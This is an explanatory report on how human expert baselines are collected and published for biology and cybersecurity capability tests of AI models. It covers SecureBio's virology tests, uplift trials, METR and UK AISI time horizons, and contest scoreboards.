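# Publishing Raw Human Baseline Data for Biology and Cyber Tests of AI

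## What is a human baseline, and what records does it leave?

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same test that developers give to an AI model. Researchers recruit people, called baseliners, score their work, and summarize the scores in one or a few figures, such as an average, that readers can compare with the model's score. In biology and cybersecurity, the baseliners are usually specialists. A developer that reports that a model outperforms experts at virology or hacking relies on such a baseline, and on records about the specialists that are rarely published.

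### Tests, scores and safeguards

A benchmark combines a dataset of questions or tasks with a metric for scoring the responses, according to the definition adopted in *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024). In a dangerous-capability benchmark, the tasks stand in for steps towards serious harm. One task might be to explain why a virus culture failed. Another might be for an AI agent, meaning a model with tools such as a web browser and a command line, to break into a practice computer network. Developers publish the results in a model report, which they often call a system card or model card.

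A raw score from such a test is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a model gets 50% of the questions right. If every question offers two choices, guessing would do as well. If the questions are open-ended, the model is far ahead of practising virologists if they average 20%, but far behind them if they average 90%. Reuel and colleagues list both a human and a random performance level among their 46 criteria for a good benchmark. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, that a score of 60% by itself gives no idea of the real-world risk.

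Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how comparing a model with a human baseline can inform a decision about safeguards. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice benchmark with images, Anthropic treats a result as notable if the model reaches the expert baseliners' average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Together with other results, this supported the judgement that the model may have what Anthropic calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models in that category, Anthropic applies protections including classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who may be exempt from the screening, and security against theft of the model.

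If the experts had averaged 0.65, the same score of 0.58 would have been below the threshold. The decision would probably have been the same, since Anthropic already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, and Mythos 5.1 also passed the company's threshold on two longer virology tasks. The baseline is one of several inputs that people weigh by judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the next version's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, the more severe biology threshold, but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have triggered it. Users notice such judgements through differences in access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations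 must apply for Mythos.

In cybersecurity, human comparisons affect the decision less directly. OpenAI defines its "Critical" threshold by what a model can do, such as find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. The definition includes no human score. To judge whether GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, OpenAI combined public and private benchmarks with expert assessments. It concluded that Astra had met it, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports stronger protections against harmful cyber actions as a result. A human baseline can affect this decision only through the benchmarks and how the experts interpret them.

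### Baselines and uplift trials

The CB-1 threshold concerns how much a model helps a beginner, whereas the virology baseline measures how well specialists do on their own. An uplift trial measures a model's help directly by comparing people who have AI assistance with people who do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes benchmark evaluations, which score a model's outputs against a fixed test set, from randomised trials, which assign people to work with or without AI and measure the effect on them. In a baseline study, the people and the model work through the same items separately.

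The two kinds of evidence can disagree. By mid-2025, leading models were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from that summer in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later pooled analysis estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold, with a range that included no benefit. So few people finished that the trial could not exclude a moderate effect, and the models are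 now more than a year old. The trial is still a good reason not to infer from a model's benchmark scores that it will make beginners competent in the laboratory.

The word "uplift" has more than one meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model. In Anthropic's system card, it can also mean a rating from 0 to 4 that an expert gives after working with the model. The same test items can also be used both to set a human baseline and to measure how much AI helps people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used existing benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, to measure how much AI helped 57 biology novices. A human score printed next to a benchmark's name may therefore come from specialists working alone or from novices using a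 chatbot.

### One baseliner, step by step

Following one person is the easiest way to see what records a baseline leaves. Hanna and her scores are invented, but the procedure draws on the one that *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes for three biology tasks for AI agents.

Before recruiting anyone, the testing organisation writes a study protocol. It specifies who counts as an expert, how many people the study needs, how long they have, what they may use, how graders will mark the work and what will disqualify it.

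**Recruitment.** Hanna, a molecular biologist, answers an advertisement on a freelance site. The organisation now holds the advertisement, her application, her consent form and her payment details. A careful organisation also records how many people saw the offer and turned it down.

**Credential check.** A staff member checks Hanna's CV against the protocol. Liu and colleagues asked for a doctorate in molecular or computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience, plus at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology or cloning and two years of programming in Python. The check leaves a CV and a verdict for Hanna and for each rejected applicant.

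**Assignment.** The test has 100 questions, and Hanna gets the 20 closest to her specialism. An assignment table records which person saw which question, and in which version of the test. The model will answer all 100, so its score and Hanna's will cover different sets of questions. McCaslin and colleagues want model reports to disclose such differences.

**Timed work.** Hanna has five hours and can use web search but not AI. Her work leaves a record of start and stop times, notes, search history and screenshots. Liu and colleagues also allowed five hours per task, paid $200 for each completed task, and checked for AI use by reviewing screenshots and comparing submissions with AI-generated answers. Preparation time varies. For *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, 24 specialists spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting their task.

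**Grading.** A grader compares Hanna's answers with the key and marks 7 of the 20 correct. The records from this step are her answers, 20 per-item scores (each one baseliner's result on one question), and any notes on doubtful cases. Graders have to decide how lenient to be. Liu and colleagues corrected simple programming errors, such as wrong indentation, before scoring. A complete record of such corrections would include each submission before and after the change.

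**Exclusion and averaging.** Hanna scored 35%. If four other baseliners scored 10%, 20%, 20% and 65%, the mean is 30%, the median is 20% and the best score is 65%. A model that scores 50% would beat the mean and the median but not the best score. Evaluators use all three kinds of comparison. Anthropic uses an average for the virology test, Liu and colleagues compare against the median baseliner in their main finding, and *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline.

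Exclusions also change the figure. If the organisation drops the 65% score because the screenshots show a chatbot, the mean falls to about 21%. If it instead drops the 10% score because that person left half the test blank, the mean rises to 35%. Real groups are not always much bigger than these five people. Liu and colleagues had between 9 and 13 baseliners per task, after excluding two incomplete submissions. The last records are therefore an exclusion log, with a reason for each case, and the calculation. With all of these records, a reader could trace a published figure back to the people, test version and conditions that produced it, a documented chain known as the figure's provenance.

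### The layers of data

The raw baseline data are the records behind the summary figures. Together with the study protocol, they form six layers, which differ considerably in what they could be used to prove and whom they could expose.

| Layer | What it could prove | Whom it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Study protocol | The organisation fixed its rules before it saw the scores, provided the document carries a reliable date. | Hardly anyone, though it may give outsiders an idea of what the test covers. |
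| Recruitment details | The "experts" had the training and experience that the report claims for them. | The baseliners, because a rare specialism and an employer can be enough to identify someone. |
| Per-person scores | The average reflects the whole group and does not hang on one or two people. | A baseliner who did badly, if colleagues or employers work out who it was. |
| Per-item scores | The people and the model faced the same questions, and one side led on particular ones. | The public, if the scores direct an attacker to the steps that stop most experts. |
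| Written answers | The graders marked correctly and treated people and model alike. | The public, if a correct answer is a usable piece of a harmful method. |
| Transcripts and recordings | The baseliners put in real effort, kept to the time limit and did not use AI. | The baseliners, through voice, screen and habits of work, and the public, through the method on display. |

Here, a transcript is any record of how a baseliner worked: notes, typed commands, or recordings of screen and sound. The layers of data also reveal more about a person when combined. A reader can learn little about someone from a row of scores labelled "participant 4". But if a second file lists participant 4 as a virologist with nine years' experience at a laboratory in Uppsala, a colleague may recognize the person. Working out who someone is from data that doesn't name them is called re-identification.

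### Why biology and cyber tests differ

Openness is good practice for most benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues want developers to provide access to the evaluation data, working code and a script that reproduces the first published results. The usual worry is contamination, where test questions or answers get into a model's training data and inflate its score. Reuel and colleagues suggest encrypting the items or adding a unique identifier to them, which can help developers find them and filter them out. If those precautions fail on a test of school mathematics, the only harm is that the test becomes unreliable.

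Tests of dangerous skills carry a further risk, because the items or answers may be sensitive. This is called an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information spreads to people who could use it to cause harm. One ABC-Bench task is to design DNA fragments that get past the screening of orders at DNA synthesis companies. Liu and colleagues point out that no published protocol for this exists. A baseliner who did the task well would have written down something that an attacker could not look up. In cybersecurity, a recording of an expert breaking into a practice network contains the working commands in order. If software still in use has the same flaw, the recording can serve as instructions for an attack.

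Waiting a year or two before publication does not necessarily remove an information hazard, which lasts as long as the method works, whereas contamination stops mattering once evaluators retire the test. One alternative to publishing everything or nothing is controlled access, in which the body that holds the data, called the custodian, releases it to approved people for approved purposes under stated conditions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a narrower arrangement for model reports. The developer leaves sensitive details out of the public version and gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. An attestation is a public statement in which a third party confirms that it has seen the withheld evidence and says what it found.

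## What have builders of biology tests released about their experts?

Builders of biology tests usually publish their experts' average score and a short description of the experts, but very little about what each expert scored or answered. Some also share the questions with approved organisations. Much of the evidence is about one organisation, SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics and makes tests that major AI developers use.

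### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a person or a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. A typical question describes an experiment that went wrong, often with an image, and lists 4 to 10 statements about the cause. The test-taker gets credit only by picking every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing on a question with seven statements would succeed about once in 128 attempts, so a low percentage can still reflect real knowledge.

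SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the team recruited its question writers by emailing virologists and talking to dozens of them at the American Society of Virology's 43rd annual meeting. Each writer needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions under double-blind conditions, and the team dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

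For the human baseline of SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test*, virologists with internet access answered sets of questions matched to their stated specialties. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, then the leading model, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their own question sets. To calculate the 94% figure, SecureBio must have had each expert's score and a record of which questions each expert answered. But the results table in a mirrored copy of the test's website has one row for each of seven models and a single row for all the experts.

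These two accounts describe the question writers in reasonable detail but include much less about the people who set the baseline. Neither gives the number of baseliners, the number of virologists who declined to take part, or the amount SecureBio paid.

Even the number of question writers is uncertain. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published the same week as the test, lists 57 expert virologists as having helped develop it, while SecureBio gives the number as 68. The larger number might include people whose questions failed the review, but neither account explains the difference.

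The baseline group may not have had either 57 or 68 members. According to AI Frontiers, the experts answered only questions that they had not helped to write or review, which suggests that the question writers and the baseline group overlapped, though perhaps not completely. If the website's percentiles are simple shares of the group, rounded to whole numbers, neither group size is possible. No number of people out of 57 rounds to 94%, and none out of 68 rounds to 86%, the figure for o4-mini.

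The accounts also differ on how models compared with the experts. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o beat 53% of them, slightly better than a typical virologist, while the website places it at the 47th percentile, slightly worse than typical. An anonymous list of the experts' scores, with the model's score on each expert's questions, would show which figure is right.

SecureBio offers the dataset free, on request, to any organisation with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety, subject to export restrictions. Model developers, research organisations, universities and government agencies can apply. The website describes the dataset as the 322 questions, and the offer does not mention the experts' answers, their scores or the record of who answered what. On these terms, an approved organisation could give the test to a model or recruit its own virologists to run a new baseline, but it could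 not check the original 22.1% baseline.

SecureBio has been stricter about another test, meant to compare experts, non-experts and models on practical laboratory questions. It wrote in a project FAQ that the test "will not be open access", and reserved the right to publish nothing, publish part of the test, or grant access under conditions that depend on the request.

VCT has also changed since its first release. The version of July 24, 2026 has 279 questions, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 that need no image. The original test had only 101 text-only questions, so at least six of the 107 must be new or rewritten. Reflection AI does not explain whether virologists took the new version or SecureBio calculated the score from older answers. If SecureBio used older answers, the experts and a 2026 model may have seen different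 wording, which matters when comparing their scores.

VCT may eventually have a second kind of baseline. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to study how experts do on the test when they work as a group. Each answer represents the agreed view of a few virologists, and SecureBio was surprised by how often individual experts failed to match it. A group that could discuss each question might score well above 22.1%, so a model that beats the average virologist working alone would not necessarily beat a group.

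### SecureBio's private tests

SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists three "non-public benchmarks" alongside VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory knowledge. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. World Class Biology (WCB) contains hard research problems that require written answers.

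Some developers do receive the questions. Reflection AI, which makes models with downloadable weights, ran all three tests on its Beam model. Its report gives the size and release date of each version: 200 MBCT questions from August 2025, 96 WCB questions from February 2026 and 100 HPCT questions from July 2026. It also gives one human reference figure per test, which it attributes to SecureBio. A score of 33% on MBCT or 31% on HPCT exceeds the median expert's score, and a score of 14% on WCB exceeds the experts' mean.

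A figure that "exceeds the median" gives only an upper limit on the median. If the median expert had scored 25% on HPCT, the statement about 31% would still be true. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which SecureBio helped to produce, gives expert scores of 32.5% on MBCT and 31.0% on HPCT. These look like the same figures before rounding, but the paper presents them as the experts' actual scores. A reader cannot be sure whether 31% is a mean, a median or a round number just above one of them.

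The HPCT figure may also be older than the questions it now accompanies. The novices in that study worked around May 2025, more than a year before the July 2026 release. The questions may have barely changed, SecureBio may have tested new experts and got the same result, or it may have carried the old figure over. A dated record of which experts answered which version would show whether the figure predates the current questions, without revealing any of them.

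SecureBio is much more open about AI models than about its human experts. When it announced a public dashboard, it promised to publish all of its AI evaluation scores, which cover nine companies, more than three years and over a dozen measures. The announcement mentions human-expert baselines only as a level that leading models have passed. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* acknowledges that individual experts' performance varied widely on ABC-Bench, the set of agent tasks described earlier. It also invites developers, researchers and policymakers to email about using the test.

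SecureBio restricts another test, ABLE, more tightly. ABLE measures whether an AI agent can use specialised biological models to enhance a human pathogen. Ben Mueller of SecureBio writes, in a piece published with Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, that the organisation is holding ABLE "for independent assessment" and not licensing it openly.

### Novices in more detail than experts

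The novice uplift study from Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers describes its 57 novices in far more detail than the experts it compares them with, which shows that a builder can release more about test-takers when it chooses to.

The novices worked on tasks from eight sets of biology tests. Ten of them, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did the longer coding tasks, each with or without AI. Across all the tests, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

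Expert baselines were available for four of the tests, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three. On VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. On HPCT, novices with AI scored 41.3%, experts 31.0% and novices without AI 10.4%. The experts scored higher than novices with AI on MBCT, 32.5% to 25.3%.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, while the novices had up to 90 minutes per task on the same three tests. The extra time probably doesn't explain all of the lead that novices with AI had over the experts, since the novices without AI had just as long and did far worse. It could explain some of the lead, but no one can estimate how much from the published averages.

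For the novices, the researchers published:

- the educational background of each of the ten people who took the written tests;
- hourly pay, which was $28 for written tasks and $50 for coding;
- the procedure, the questions they asked participants after each task, and the number of people per task;
- charts that plot each participant's final score against the time of submission;
- sample notes from participants with and without AI, chosen at random for each test;
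- the codebook for labelling the notes, with definitions and examples.

The paper reports the experts' average scores, the time limit and the rules on resources. It doesn't give the number of experts, their qualifications or the spread of their scores.

Even the few sample notes give readers something to check. The researchers defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. But one participant, working on a LAB-Bench task without AI, wrote of relying on "my past wet lab work", meaning hands-on work with biological samples. That could have been a single college course, and one remark does not undermine the study. But the researchers relied on participants' own reports to screen for experience, and the note gives readers outside the team a reason to ask how that screening worked.

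The researchers hold much more data than they released. Participants submitted a best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes, and uploaded their working notes. The platform logged their queries to the AI models, except those to one research tool. The paper has no data availability statement, so it neither offers these records nor sets terms for requesting them.

The researchers also counted how many choices a novice would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. They report that novices with AI came closer than novices without it. The same calculation for the experts, who scored 22% on VCT, would show whether many of their wrong answers were off by a single statement, but it would require their answers to each question.

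### LAB-Bench and LifeSciBench

LAB-Bench is a set of multiple-choice tests of practical research skills, such as reading figures and planning DNA cloning. Its questions and answers are public, unlike those of SecureBio's tests. Publishing questions can spoil a later human baseline as well as a model's score. In the novice study, a few participants found LAB-Bench questions posted in full online, along with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They kept LAB-Bench because participants could find only a few of its questions, and asked participants not to look at the answers.

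Builders of biology tests may publish their questions without publishing records about the experts who answered them. Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) compared models with reported expert baselines for parts of LAB-Bench, and AI Frontiers quotes an expert average of 79% for the part that tests laboratory protocols. Readers can use such averages to compare a model with the experts as a group, but not to see how individual experts did.

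OpenAI's *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes its experts in detail but does not compare them with models. The 173 scientists who wrote its 750 research tasks all had doctorates and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. A separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks. The reviewers averaged 12 years of experience and 14 peer-reviewed publications, and 97% held a doctorate or equivalent.

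The reviewers judged whether the tasks were realistic and well grounded, and 98.3% agreed that the tasks reflected real work in the life sciences. They did not take the test to set a human baseline. The published results compare five AI models with one another. A reader who sees "453 experts" next to a model's score could easily assume that the model was compared with them.

Liu, Ho and colleagues give the experts' credentials only as totals and minimum requirements. They thank the experts as a group and leave out their names "at the request of the vendor", the company that coordinated them. They do not say whether the experts themselves wanted to be named.

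### The reasons builders give

The reasons builders give for withholding material mostly concern the tests and the methods in them. Liu, Ho and colleagues say that licensing, privacy, proprietary information and biological safety may limit what OpenAI releases from LifeSciBench. They also excluded or restricted content that could create biological risks if it spread.

The novice study's impact statement calls the findings an "attention hazard", meaning they could draw attention to a dangerous possibility. The researchers published anyway, arguing that secrecy would hide a changing risk and hinder efforts to govern it. As a precaution, they left out operational detail and focused on aggregated results. Scale Labs adds in its summary of the study that it protected participants' privacy and kept the benchmarks confidential.

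SecureBio addressed part of the risk when it designed VCT by leaving out a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. It describes the remaining techniques as standard ones that researchers use every day. The VCT website lists conditions for access but gives no reasons for them.

These explanations are good reasons to withhold questions, answers and working notes, but weaker reasons to withhold a list of scores without names or questions. Such a list contains no laboratory methods and doesn't breach the licence on the test items. Privacy is the most relevant objection, because specialists in a small group may recognise one another. But the novice study charted individual scores and listed ten people's educational backgrounds, so its researchers evidently considered some disclosure about individuals acceptable. None of the builders explains why anonymous expert scores need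 stronger protection.

SecureBio has also shared sensitive files under conditions. The files are a collection of biology papers that researchers use to test whether a model can be made to forget hazardous knowledge. SecureBio asks applicants for their names, affiliations and collaborators, and forbids them to pass the files on without permission. The application form does not cover human baseline data.

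| Test or study | Who the experts were | Experts' scores | Experts' answers and notes | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Public in outline | Average public, with the share of experts each model beat | Not mentioned in the access offer | On request, for organisations with a track record |
| MBCT, HPCT and WCB | Described only in general terms | One reference figure per test in Reflection AI's report | Not mentioned with those figures | Private, but shared with some developers |
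| Novice uplift study | Few details of the experts; backgrounds of ten novices public | Averages for experts; individual scores for novices in charts | None for experts; sample notes for novices | A mix of public and private tests |
| LifeSciBench | Credentials public as totals; names withheld | No human baseline reported | Not applicable | Release may be limited |

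## What have builders of cyber tests released about their experts?

Builders of cyber tests have released more about their human experts than builders of biology tests have. Several have published data on individual tasks, and one research team has shared the keystrokes of skilled attackers. But it is often unclear whether a figure for human performance comes from someone doing the task or from an estimate, and the calculations tend to leave out failed attempts.

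### Why the baseline is usually a time

Many hacking tests give no partial credit. A task might hide a secret string, known as a flag, inside a flawed program, and the person or model either finds it or doesn't. Experts will often succeed given enough time, so the share who find the flag depends heavily on the time limit. The time an expert needs is a more useful measure of difficulty, and it puts very different tasks on one scale, from typing a single command to working through a network for days.

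METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, turns these human times into a figure for each model. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. To calculate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fit a curve to each model's results. Written without logarithms, the formula is:

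p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A model's horizon depends directly on how long the tasks take people. If every human time were twice as long and the model's results stayed the same, its horizon would double. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours, and the model is usually much faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

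### METR's timed professionals

Much of METR's human data comes from HCAST, a set of tasks in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. The baseliners worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for doing it faster than other baseliners. According to Kwa and colleagues, the baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

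Kwa and colleagues based their human times on 286 successful HCAST attempts out of roughly 460. The rest include failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools, but these totals don't show how many there were of each. The paper also reports the 286 successes out of a total of 558 attempts, which includes attempts at RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning tasks. The success rate is 62% using the first total and 51% using the second.

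METR has published its analysis code and data. The data include a human time for each task and show whether it comes from timed attempts or an estimate. METR keeps most of the tasks private. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the wording and solutions are public for 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the current set. Kwa and colleagues give contamination as the reason for withholding the rest, and do not mention misuse.

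Anyone with the results can check whether the public tasks distort them. METR found that dropping those tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, whose tasks are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at such problems. There are so few long tasks that a handful of results can move the horizon by hours.

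METR has published some findings from the recordings, but its public page links only to code and data. Staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and noted how the baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took 25% to 75% of the time. The human time for a short task may therefore depend as much on the instructions as on the difficulty of the work.

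The data have already been useful to outsiders. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), by a pseudonymous writer who had contributed one task, describes where that task's estimated time came from. No baseliner had completed the task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the writer had recruited. The writer and the tester both earned more if the reported number was higher. METR's dataset lists 18 hours for the easier version of the task and 10 for the harder one.

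That looks like an error, but it may not matter much to the overall trend. When abstractapplic removed every task with an estimated time, the forecast of when AI would complete month-long tasks barely changed. Another test, which kept only fully private HCAST tasks, at first moved the forecast later, to 2039. Two METR researchers pointed out that this had also removed all the shortest tasks, which made the trend much less reliable. After a correction, the forecast was mid-2030. Both sides could settle this quickly because they were working from the same files.

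Human timing data are scarcest for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. Leading models now complete many of the shorter tasks, so their horizons depend increasingly on times that nobody has measured. Thomas Kwa put the cost of baselining for the original paper at more than $150,000, excluding some infrastructure.

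### The dispute over failed attempts

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times and leaves out the people who failed. abstractapplic argues that leaving them out makes the human times too low, especially for hard tasks. Baseliners could drop a task that was going badly, and most had to stop after about eight hours. A task that takes people 1 to 100 hours could get much the same time as one that takes 1 to 10 hours, because only the quick finishers would count.

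Suppose five people try a task. Three succeed, after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the other two give up after 8 hours each. The geometric mean of the three successful times (the cube root of their product) is 2 hours. If METR counted the failed attempts as 8 hours each, the geometric mean of all five times would be about 3.5 hours. Even that is probably too low, since the two people who gave up hadn't finished.

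Now suppose the last two got bored and left after half an hour. Counting their attempts as half-hour completions would cut the mean to about 1.1 hours, even though they didn't solve the task. To handle failures properly, an analyst needs to know how long each failed attempt lasted and why the person stopped.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for using only successful attempts. Estimating how the chance of success grows with time on each task would take many more attempts. They also wanted to exclude failures whose causes have no equivalent for an AI model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. METR's pay scheme probably added to such failures, because baseliners could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to an easier task.

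Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures biases METR's human times downwards, most of all on longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the paper's main authors, discusses survival analysis, a statistical method that would treat an abandoned eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours. Using it would lengthen the measured times. In March 2026, METR still listed accounting for failed baselines among the improvements it had not been able to make.

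If the human times are too short, a model's horizon is also too short, which makes the model look less capable than it is. This is the more worrying kind of error in a test of dangerous skills. Other errors can make a model look more capable than it is. METR estimates that random noise in the task times could be inflating the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, and that correcting for it would perhaps cut the figure by 25–40%. METR's contractors also lack the background knowledge of people who do similar work every day. On a few issues from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

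The failures can also serve as a baseline. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with METR's baseliners at each task length, instead of with a fixed success rate such as 50%. By that measure, GPT-5 was at least as reliable as the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon was 2.3 hours. METR would object that its baseliners' success rate is artificially low. It calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the baseliners themselves, even though they could be paid for up to 8 hours per task.

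METR's argument is convincing for people who guessed or abandoned the task, but much less convincing for someone who worked seriously for eight hours and still failed. METR has screen and audio recordings that could help tell these cases apart. A table giving the length of each failed attempt and a short reason for stopping would let others test how much the choice matters, without showing anyone's screen.

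### The UK AI Security Institute's estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a similar method but has published far less about individual tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained tasks in areas such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacks on websites. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks, and experts estimated how long the rest would take.

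The post reports each model's horizon and how fast horizons are growing, with the uncertainty in both. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The post does not give the number of experts, the time for each task or a list of the tasks AISI timed. AISI does state the main weaknesses, which are that only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and just a few of the human baselines cover those six tasks.

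The latest models in the post could complete tasks at this end of the scale. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt, even with a limit on how much text it could process. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

METR compared estimated and measured times for the same tasks, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. If AISI's expert estimates are about as accurate, a task listed at 12 hours could easily take anywhere from 3 to 48.

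Timing one person is only slightly better. METR found that 80% of single successful attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true time. Under METR's model of the noise, the mean of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6. The label "timed with experts" is therefore much more informative with the number of people who finished.

AISI could publish that count for each task, along with the human time and whether that time was measured, while keeping the tasks secret. METR already does something close to this.

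### From estimates to ten professionals

Lyptus Research, a nonprofit in Australia, grew out of a hobby project that had almost no human data of its own. Its founder, Sean Peters, had applied METR's method to five sets of hacking and command-line tasks. Peters (2025) explains in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* that the human times for four of the sets were estimates, mostly made with help from an AI model. Peters, a software engineer, relied more heavily on AI as the tasks got harder.

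The fifth set, CyBench, had better evidence. Its 40 tasks, about 7% of the 552 in the study, come from past hacking contests, and Peters used the time at which the first team solved each one. He had hoped to collect more solving times from contest websites, but most of the old pages were gone or inaccessible. The people who assembled the contest-based test sets did not reply to his requests. Later that year, in *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) named the lack of professional baselines as one of the study's clear limitations.

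The 2026 study from Lyptus partly fixed this. Peters describes a human expert study with 10 professional security practitioners in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a page about the grant that helped pay for the work. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and that all the data are available online. Lyptus Research lists one public dataset on Hugging Face, named after cyber task horizons.

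Each of the ten professionals would have to complete about 29 different tasks to provide just one time for each of the 291 tasks, and some tasks take hours. Some of the times may therefore still be estimates, and neither Peters nor The Decoder says how many. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, an advertisement with a deadline in March 2026, offered paid work on tasks suited to each person's skills. If the ten professionals worked on the same terms, their times represent specialists working in their own areas.

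In 2025, Peters found that horizons had doubled every five months since 2019. The 2026 study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Better data on human times may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and models also changed. A reader with both datasets could recalculate the trend on the shared tasks, first with the old times and then with the new ones.

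### Contest scoreboards

As Peters's use of CyBench suggests, capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) are a large source of human results that AI evaluators did not have to collect. Teams in these contests race to find hidden flags, and the organisers usually post a public scoreboard under team names. The scoreboard shows what each team solved, which is close to per-item scores. Builders of biology tests rarely publish such scores for their experts.

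Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, entered AI agents in two such contests in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) links to the full scoreboards from both contests and to performance data from the first. The first contest had 403 registered teams and 20 challenges. The second, an annual event called Cyber Apocalypse, had 8,129 teams and 62 challenges.

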